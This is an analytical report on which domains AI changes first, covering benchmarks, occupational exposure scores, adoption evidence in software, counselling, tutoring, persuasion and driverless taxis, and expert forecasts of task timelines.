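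All of these results come from skills that somebody found a way to measure. Companies can then train towards the same measurements, which tends to raise the benchmark score more than the broader skill it stands for. For both reasons, progress is likely to be faster on benchmarks than on everything else, on average, and a forecast for counselling that uses the growth rate of coding scores will probably be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up in 2024, but it similarly warns that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

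The bias also weakens the claim that soft-feedback domains lag. If benchmarks for such domains are rare, a large improvement in them could go unrecorded. GDPval measures one such domain, professional work judged by experts, and few people would have predicted that it would come near the front of the order. The order in the table also doesn't let us separate the effect of grading from the effect of the neglect that Paleka describes.

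More tests graded by people would help, but grading is slow and expensive and must be repeated for each new model. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whose own team had experts review AI-written papers, welcomed METR's move towards creative tasks, according to Newsroom America. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks that are hard to check will remain difficult to establish.

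## What do studies of occupations and tasks predict?

Unlike benchmarks, economists' method covers nearly every occupation, including counselling. Economists split each occupation into tasks, rate whether AI could do or speed up each one, and combine the ratings into an exposure score. Most take the tasks from O*NET, a US government database of more than 17,000 tasks across 900 to 1,000 occupations.

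### Scoring one occupation by hand

The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They measure whether AI could at least halve the time a person takes to do a task, with no loss of quality. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The 0.5 reflects the cost of building that software. Core tasks count twice as much as supplementary ones.

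The table works through a counsellor's job. The five tasks and their ratings are invented.

| Task | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold counselling sessions | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Respond to clients in crisis | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Write notes from a recording of the session | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Draft referral letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep a list of local services up to date | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
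| Total | 8 | | 2.5 |

The counsellor's exposure is 2.5 / 8, or 31%. It would be 13% if we counted only the tasks that a model can speed up by itself, and 50% if we gave full weight to the tasks that need extra software. These figures happen to be close to the human raters' averages across all occupations, which were 30%, 14% and 46% respectively.

An exposure of 31% doesn't mean that AI will do 31% of the work or replace 31% of counsellors. The figure is the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. It also doesn't depend on how long tasks take, so sessions have only a quarter of the weight even if they fill 60% of this counsellor's week.

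A single rating can change the result a lot. Exposure would rise to 44% if a rater thought a model with extra software could halve the time sessions take, and to 56% if the rater thought the model could do so alone. Eloundou and colleagues found that raters had trouble with tasks of this kind, where a norm calls for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling. Human raters and GPT-4 chose the same rating only about two thirds of the time. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric. The average exposure was 0.14 with one model and 0.51 with another, so scores depend heavily on the rater.

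### From 2013 to 2026

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability that computers could entirely take over each of 702 occupations. This was a decade before language models became popular. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine measures of what a job requires, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and applied it to all 702. They expected the barriers to automation for the next decade or two to include creative skills, social skills, and perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings.

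Transport, office support and factory work had the highest estimated risk of automation. The probability was 3% for substance abuse counsellors, 4% each for lawyers and applications developers, and 17% for middle school teachers. It was 48% for computer programmers, whom the US classification separates from developers. Mathematicians had a probability of 5% because their job requires so much creativity.

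The statistical model reproduced the researchers' labels well, which shows that the labels were consistent but not that they were right about the future. The clearest wrong prediction was about mathematics. When GPT-4 rated the tasks for Eloundou and colleagues, mathematicians came top with 100%, and AI has since solved many open problems. Frey and Osborne's reasoning has held up better than their list. They wrote that producing novelty is fairly easy for a computer, and that the main obstacle to automating creativity is stating what people value clearly enough for a program to use. This is the problem of building a grader, and mathematics, though a creative field, already had one in the proof checker.

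In 2023, human raters judged survey researchers (84%), writers (83%) and interpreters (82%) the most exposed to AI. Scores were higher for jobs that rely on programming or writing and lower for jobs that rely on science or critical thinking. Computing and mathematics jobs averaged 94% on these ratings, according to Anthropic. Jobs that need the most preparation, which include law, averaged 43%. Teachers scored lower than people who work entirely at a computer, because AI can mark homework but can't manage a classroom. Counsellors scored below the median. Software jobs therefore moved from near the bottom of the list to near the top within ten years, while counselling scored low both times.

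The third generation of scores uses records of what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to occupational tasks, and in March 2026 Anthropic turned these records into a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if the 2023 ratings classify it as feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. Uses where Claude does the whole task get full weight, and uses where it assists a person get half. The measure also weights tasks by the time they take, which corrects one fault in the counsellor example. Programmers score highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and data entry keyers. Computing and mathematics jobs as a whole score only 33%, about a third of their theoretical exposure, and 30% of workers are in jobs with no measurable use. Anthropic lists representing clients in court among the tasks AI still can't do.

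A task can appear in the records even if Claude doesn't do it well. Anthropic's January 2026 report therefore also weighted tasks by Claude's success rate, and found that Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

Observed exposure includes only work-related use, so it would count a counsellor's use of Claude to draft notes but not a person's use of Claude instead of seeing a counsellor. A chatbot could therefore take over a good deal of what counsellors do without raising their exposure score. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that conversations about emotional support become more common at weekends, when personal use rises to almost half of all chats.

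### Did the scores predict use?

The 2023 ratings predicted fairly well which tasks people would use Claude for. Tasks that a model could speed up on its own made up about 15% of all tasks, but they account for 68% of the use that Anthropic recorded. Roughly half of all tasks were rated 0, and they account for 3% of use. Software tasks alone may explain part of this match, since programmers are heavily represented among Claude's users. The ratings also did not predict which feasible tasks would see no use. For example, authorising drug refills had the top rating, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it.

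Anthropic also compared its measure with official US projections of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, while the 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. This is a weak test because the projections are themselves forecasts.

### Did they predict employment?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of an effect on jobs. It uses monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of US firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, and divides occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed groups therefore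 had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and pay hardly changed. Total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

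Whether AI caused the shortfall is disputed. US interest rates rose sharply in the same period, which could have hurt some occupations more than others. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers reply that rates do not explain well a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs. But the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

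Anthropic looked for an effect on unemployment instead and found none that it could distinguish from zero. It compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those in jobs where nobody used Claude, using a national survey that could have revealed a difference of about one percentage point. A study by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale, which Anthropic cites, found no unusual change in the mix of occupations. But Anthropic also found that young people had become 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was only just statistically significant. These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and may take other work or go back to university.

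If AI is the cause, exposure scores identified roughly which occupations it would affect, but not which workers within them or whether employment would rise or fall. A programmer aged 23 and one aged 50 have the same score, yet employment fell only for the younger group. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, checkable tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. If so, AI's effects would depend on how easily work can be checked, both across occupations and between junior and senior work within the same occupation.

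### Rating tasks by how easily AI can learn them

Exposure scores of the usual kind describe what a model can do, whereas the argument about checkable domains concerns what it can be trained to do. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built an index for this purpose. A language model first decides whether a task needs a physical body, in which case it scores 0, as 44% of tasks do. The model then rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how reliably someone could verify the result, how cheaply a developer could simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. The score is

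100 × (average rating − 1) / 9

Data entry keyers rank first, at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computing and mathematics jobs have the highest average of any broad group, at 56, and construction has the lowest, at 8. Two other language models produced nearly the same ranking.

The index and the 2023 scores have a correlation of 0.91 across occupations, mostly because both rate physical work low. Among non-physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.38, and with the human raters' version of the 2023 scores it is slightly negative (−0.10). Biochemists, physicists, editors and writers have high exposure, but it is hard to train AI to do their work. Air traffic controllers and power plant operators have low exposure because their work involves little text, but its results are clear and a simulator can reproduce them, which makes it easier to train AI to do. For office and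 professional work, a general exposure score is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of trainability, and a poor way to forecast which domains will change first if checkable ones lead.

The rubric for this index uses the outcomes of psychotherapy as its example of contested professional judgement, at the opposite end of the scale from code that compiles. Yet mental health counsellors, family therapists and substance abuse counsellors all score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation. This is probably because many occupations consist largely of physical tasks that score 0. The average occupation scores 29, while the average non-physical task scores 52. If the median is close to 29, counsellors score in the mid-thirties, well below typical desk work.

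A plain average of eight ratings may also overrate tasks that are impossible to check. A task rated 1 for verification and 9 for everything else would score 78, more than data entry, even though nobody could tell a good attempt from a bad one. Such tasks are probably rare, because those that are hard to verify usually score low on most of the other properties too. More seriously, nobody has yet tested the index against what AI later learned to do or which tasks employers automated.

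### When checking becomes the scarce part

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls far less, because it depends on people's time and experience. As AI output becomes abundant, the human capacity to check it and take responsibility for it becomes the scarce resource. Economists have long described technology as "skill-biased" when it favours skilled workers. Catalini and colleagues expect the next changes to be "measurability-biased", with the price of easily measured work falling towards the price of computing power and income shifting to people who can verify results or insure against their failure.

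Suppose an AI reviews a contract for $10 and a lawyer charges $200 to check the review. Making the AI a hundred times cheaper reduces the total from $210 to $200.10. If the AI instead writes a program that can be tested for a few cents, the same improvement cuts the total cost by almost 99%. This is Amdahl's law applied to prices. It implies that faster AI research would reduce costs by a much larger percentage for work that is cheap to check than for other work, even if AI became equally good at both.

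The argument depends on verification remaining a human job. But the model judge in *TherapyGym* was about as good as a second clinician, so some of the checking is already becoming cheap. Catalini and colleagues could answer that an AI judge can't be held liable. That is a good point about contracts and prescriptions, but it has less force where users don't insist on a check, such as when someone confides in a chatbot at night.

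### Using exposure to forecast the order

Frey and Osborne suggested reading their probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-risk occupations changing first. By that timeline, the work of lorry drivers (79%) should have changed long before that of applications developers (4%), yet software became one of the first fields in which people used AI widely. Eloundou and colleagues made no prediction about timing, and their ratings don't account for it. Two tasks can both be rated 0.5 even if one needs a month of programming and the other needs ten years of changes to hospital records.

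Exposure scores also cannot exceed 100%. Computing and mathematics jobs already score 94%, so their score would hardly rise even if AI became ten times better at programming. Counsellors' scores have much more room to rise. If automated research improved AI equally in both domains, counselling would therefore appear to change faster in later editions of the scores.

The larger problem is that each rating reflects the models its rater had in mind. Eloundou and colleagues began from the language models of early 2023. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink told their raters to consider methods plausible within five years, including AI judges, but to exclude speculative breakthroughs. Automated research matters for the forecast largely because it might produce such breakthroughs.

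In Anthropic's June survey, about 9,700 regular Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do now and what share it could do in a year. People in occupations highly exposed to AI gave higher figures for the present, but respondents expected about the same increase across occupations, including construction management and software engineering. This only weakly supports the view that progress will be broad, because respondents chose from just five wide bands and construction managers who use Claude are unlikely to be typical of their occupation. Respondents also had no reason to assume a sudden speed-up in AI research.

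Recording why a task scores 0 would help this forecast more. The invented counsellor's sessions score 0 partly because nobody can reliably grade them, a dishwasher's work scores 0 because it needs a robot, and a court appearance scores 0 partly because the law requires a qualified person. Automated researchers could work directly on the grading problem. They could design a better robot, but somebody would still have to build it, and they could not change who may appear in court.

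## Why does use in practice not follow capability?

Rules about who may appear in court can keep people from using an AI system there, however good its legal arguments are. If use follows capability in any field, it should do so in software, which has few such rules. Most programmers need no licence, already work at computers, and can test whatever an AI system gives them.

### Software: more code than people can review

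In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that the company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gives a more cautious estimate of AI's effect, an increase of 46%.

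The company set no limit on AI use, yet a developer's output rose by only about 12% at first and took roughly nine months to double. Better models may explain part of the later rise, but their effect can't be separated from that of practice in this data. AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain.

The number of changes needing review roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The company could make this switch without outside approval. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that is a crude test of quality because it catches only faults that somebody notices and considers serious.

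After a code change is accepted, more work remains before it becomes part of a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code. Their pull requests rose 2.5-fold, close to the doubling at the company. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

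The gap between the 180% increase in saved changes and the 30% increase in releases is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish software. Without those agents, saved changes increased by 140%, which is fairer to compare with the 30%.

Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. A stage then produces

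(0.5 × *c*⁻³ + 0.5 × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *c* is the code coming in and *h* is the human effort. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. If that output then enters a second stage of the same kind, the gain shrinks to 10%. The calculation holds human effort fixed, so the gains would be larger if people moved from writing code to reviewing and releasing it.

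Use also depends on customers. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, especially in Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

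### Counselling: use before evidence

In counselling, use came before capability. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, classified a large sample of conversations by topic. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, compared with 4.2% for computer programming. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% is some 340 million. This shows that soft feedback did not prevent large-scale use. It doesn't show that counselling is almost half as common as coding, because many of those messages were not requests for support and programmers also use other AI products.

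People can turn to a chatbot for help without anyone else's agreement. They can open one at night without a referral, an appointment or a fee, and no clinic has to buy anything. Their alternative may also be no help.

Chatbots designed as therapy have reached the public more slowly. The first randomised trial of one based on generative AI, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, came out in March 2025. Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Participants had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among users with anxiety, considerably more than on the waiting list.

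A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people may improve just because they get attention or expect to get better. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a user's safety and 13 times to correct a bad reply. This supervision is affordable for a hundred users but not for hundreds of millions. ChatGPT reached that many people without a comparable trial or supervision.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a March 2025 paper from MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial of everyday chatbot use, rather than treatment, with 981 people. Participants who used the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

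There is also evidence of serious risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure doesn't measure how the chatbot affected them. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan it, which the company disputes. Individual cases can show how a chatbot might fail, but not how often it causes or prevents harm.

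Illinois responded to such risks in August 2025 with a law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law sets no performance standard that a chatbot could meet to qualify, so improving a chatbot would not make it legal. The law restricts clinics and companies that offer AI therapy much more clearly than it restricts someone who confides in a general chatbot. It may therefore lead people to use products that nobody designed or tested for therapy.

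### Teaching: access without use

An AI tutor can teach as well as a person under controlled conditions. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave students an hour with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor, or unrelated videos, and tested them before and after on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. The average difference between AI and human tutors was 0.6 points, which met the study's standard for equivalence, although the result for verbal questions alone did not. One AI tutor cost about seven cents a session.

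The students had set aside an hour for this, and the researchers excluded those who made little effort, which a school cannot do. The table compares the effects found in four randomised trials in ordinary courses, measured in standard deviations of students' results.

| Setting | How the AI entered the course | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, school mathematics | Teachers planned lessons around it | 69% of students reached 12 hours in about two months | +0.26 |
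| Tennessee, remedial mathematics | One click away during practice | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland | Optional assistant on the course website | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | Instructors designed its role | – | +0.32 |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial of 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers introduced a topic, had students work on it in pairs with Gemini, and then led a discussion. The gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Stronger students gained more. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the devices and the new lesson format.

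*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor attached to the exercises on the teaching site Khan Academy, in Tennessee. Students had time to use it during the school day, and 96% tried it. But they consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Their gains were about the same as those from Khan Academy's exercises without an AI tutor. The paper concludes that engagement, not access, was the main limit. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice.

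The Maryland result looks like evidence of harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors an assistant based on GPT-4o, then compared classes taking the same course. Classes with the assistant had lower grades, and their students participated much less in online course activities. Across all courses, the difference in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

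Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only 15% of students used the assistant. If they accounted for the whole fall in grades, each would have had to lose about two standard deviations or more, which is hard to believe. Other differences between the small number of instructors probably explain the fall better. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades, though it is good evidence that students may ignore an optional assistant.

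By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students learned more with AI. The trial measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, so students could not have raised their scores by having AI do the work.

These trials used different models, ages and subjects, so no single factor can explain all the differences. But the larger gains came where teachers had decided how students would use the AI. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) calls the usual outcome the "five-percent problem", because only about one student in twenty uses educational software as recommended. It also reports on Goblins, a mathematics tutor in Arizona that let students talk aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher. Half of 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week with it, but only 6% used it for at least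 half an hour a week. Better design can apparently get students to use a tutor a little, which suggests that some of what looks like an adoption problem is the AI's lack of a skill that good human tutors have, noticing when a student has stopped trying.

### Persuasion: a measurable social skill

AI already persuades people better than experts do in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters did. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to AI raised the average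 donation by 21p, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

Persuasion is social, but researchers can measure its immediate effect within minutes. This makes it easier to check than counselling, so AI's success at persuasion is weak evidence about its ability in skills that have no such measure. The immediate effect can also overstate lasting change. Among participants who answered again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, AI's effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

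AI's advantage came largely from how much information it supplied. When researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

Almost nothing prevents a campaign from using this skill, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already hold automated conversations with voters. The main obstacle is keeping voters' attention. Participants were paid, and their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would give to a stranger's chatbot. Better arguments would help with this only if they also made people want to keep talking. Even wide use could therefore have a modest effect on elections, although AI is better than experts in conversation.

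### Driving: a safe average and an unsafe pattern

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Several cars had driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police car that was holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway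 operations of its self-driving cars*).

The two facts are compatible. Most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets, so a low average injury rate is weak evidence of how safely the cars drive through freeway construction. Every car running the same software may also misread a row of cones in the same way, whereas one person's mistake doesn't affect how other people drive. A regulator therefore has reason to act on a repeated error before anyone is hurt, even if the cars are safer than people on average.

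Waymo's cars were no less capable on 12 November than on 10 November, but a regulator had restricted their use. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, so in this case a better system could restore that use.

### The factors that govern adoption

The table gives rough judgements about what stands between a capable system and its use.

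| Application | Who can start using it | Who must approve | Who bears the cost of an error | What limits use or its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | A developer or employer | Usually the employer | The company and its customers; often reversible | Human review and release |
| General chatbot used for support | Anyone | Nobody | Mostly the user; possibly irreversible | The user's trust |
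| Chatbot sold as therapy | A patient or clinic | Lawmakers and regulators | The patient and the provider | Licensing and clinical supervision |
| School tutor | A school or teacher | The school | The student, gradually | Lesson planning and students' effort |
| Persuasion by text | Any campaign | Mostly nobody | The people it misleads | Attention |
| Driverless taxi | The operator | State regulators | Passengers and other road users | Permits for each place and type of road |

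How quickly a tool comes into use depends mostly on whether people can adopt it by themselves. The products in the two counselling rows could use the same model, but only one needs permission. Students can also use a chatbot on their own, but their school still decides the lessons and exams, so private use doesn't change the school much.

The consequences of an error matter most when someone other than the user is held responsible for it. A software company can let AI review more of its code because it can reverse a bad change. Mistakes in a clinic can be irreversible, as when a patient dies by suicide, and staff can lose their licences. So far, general chatbots have spread without courts settling who is liable for their advice. If judges hold developers liable, developers may restrict emotional conversations, and use could fall while capability rises.

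People review code because colleagues and customers depend on it, and this review slows coding. Someone who confides in a chatbot is usually the only person who judges its replies, and may judge them poorly. Counselling by chatbot can spread faster than coding agents partly because it lacks the safeguard of review by others.

### Do these factors delay the order or set it?

If these factors only cause delays, use will eventually follow capability. The software study gives this view some support. Human review had become a bottleneck, and within months the company had moved much of it to AI. Demirer and colleagues also expect the constraint to loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages. An AI that drives better could satisfy a regulator, and a more engaging AI tutor could hold a student's attention. So some obstacles that look institutional are partly limits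 of capability, and AI research could remove them.

But a delay can also reverse an order:

date of wide use = date of sufficient capability + delay

Suppose AI becomes good enough for one application in year 2, but approval takes another six years. It becomes good enough for a second application in year 7, and that one spreads in six months. The second application reaches wide use in year 7.5, six months before the first does in year 8. Now suppose automated research makes capability arrive five times as fast while the delays stay the same. AI is then good enough for the two applications after 0.4 and 1.4 years, and they reach wide use after 6.4 and 1.9 years. The second application now reaches wide use four and a half years before the first.

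Faster research therefore makes adoption delays matter more in determining which applications change first, unless it shortens those delays too. It could shorten some of them, since AI can prepare permit applications and help companies replace old software sooner. But a school year would last just as long, and a legislature that has banned AI therapy may not reconsider merely because the models improved.

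Under the formula, people also wait to use AI until it is sufficiently capable, which is false for emotional support. They started using chatbots when these seemed better than the available alternative, long before the chatbots met a clinician's standard. The standard for "sufficient" therefore differs by application, and a patient, an employer or a regulator may set it. California expected Waymo to do more than outperform human drivers on average, while ChatGPT's users could turn to it for support as soon as they found it helpful.

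The view that these factors only cause delays fits software best, because one company can buy the AI, check its work and change its own procedures. For therapy and driving, the evidence favours the stronger view that rules and habits also help determine which applications change first. A breakthrough in counselling could reach users of a general chatbot in its next update but remain illegal as a therapy product in Illinois.

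## How can the order be forecast and the forecast scored?

For a decade, AI researchers have been forecasting the order in which AI would become able to do different tasks. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when each of 32 tasks would become feasible for AI (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The table lists seven of these tasks and the year by which the researchers gave each an even chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023 and is the source for the three tasks marked as done by then. The other entries in the last column are judgements.

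| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not done |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | Done by February 2023 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | Unclear |
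| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Almost certainly done |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Largely done |

The researchers expected robots to fold laundry 38 years before AI could do research mathematics, and the opposite happened. A robot from the French company Gobano folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, but at only 68% of a human worker's pace, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *Robots are finally folding towels*. The American start-up Sunday put its Memo robot into 20 homes in autumn 2026, where it folded 1,860 garments and needed no remote control for 99.8% of the working time, according to 周 (2026) in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. Other physical skills have come faster. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, reports that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost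 a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. One likely reason is that running is easier to simulate than cloth.

Respondents to later surveys made the same mistake about mathematics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Of the 39 tasks, respondents gave the latest date to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which they put 27 years away. They also most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last that AI could fully automate. Three years later, in November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several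 proof checkers. The survey's wording required AI to work without further human input, so a collaboration might not count, but the 2023 forecasts gave little reason to expect even that by 2026.

The researchers' forecasts also changed slowly. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had put nearly the same questions to a new group, and 738 people responded. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between that survey and the next, yet the average date for the 32 shared tasks moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later.

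### Did the forecasters get the order right?

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks from 2016 had become feasible by February 2023, close to the nine the researchers had expected. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. When Levermore randomly reassigned the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about the order.

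The researchers probably knew less than this comparison implies. Levermore tried only one random reassignment, which scored worse than the average of about 0.27 across all possible reassignments. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, and so did not forecast an order, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' score therefore came mostly from getting the number of successes right, although Levermore's rounding of their probabilities made it somewhat worse.

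The researchers gave eight tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by then. AI had achieved four of them, but not laundry or three computer games. Six tasks came earlier than expected: writing Python, transcribing speech, making a video from a photograph, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question.

This record only partly supports the view that AI improves first in domains where answers can be checked. Coding and mathematics came early, which fits that view. But answering questions without definite answers also came early, probably because pretraining improved it without a grader. Computer games came late even though they have perfect scoring and unlimited practice. AI companies may have lost interest in them once language models began to work, which would fit Paleka's argument about neglect.

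### Current forecasts by occupation

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecasts US employment in 15 occupations. On 5 December 2026, its median forecasts for the change from 2025 to 2035 were −10.4% for software developers, −5.2% for lawyers, −3.3% for school teachers and +4.0% for physicians. The 15 occupations don't include counsellors. The uncertainty is much larger than the differences between occupations. For developers, the middle half of the forecast runs from −32% to +5%.

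The forecasts mostly match the exposure scores, but Metaculus points out two exceptions. Forecasters expect only a mild decline in teachers' employment, because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom, and they expect robots to replace some warehouse workers, whose exposure scores are low. These forecasts can change quickly. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which describes the first round, reported that forecasters expected teachers' employment to grow.

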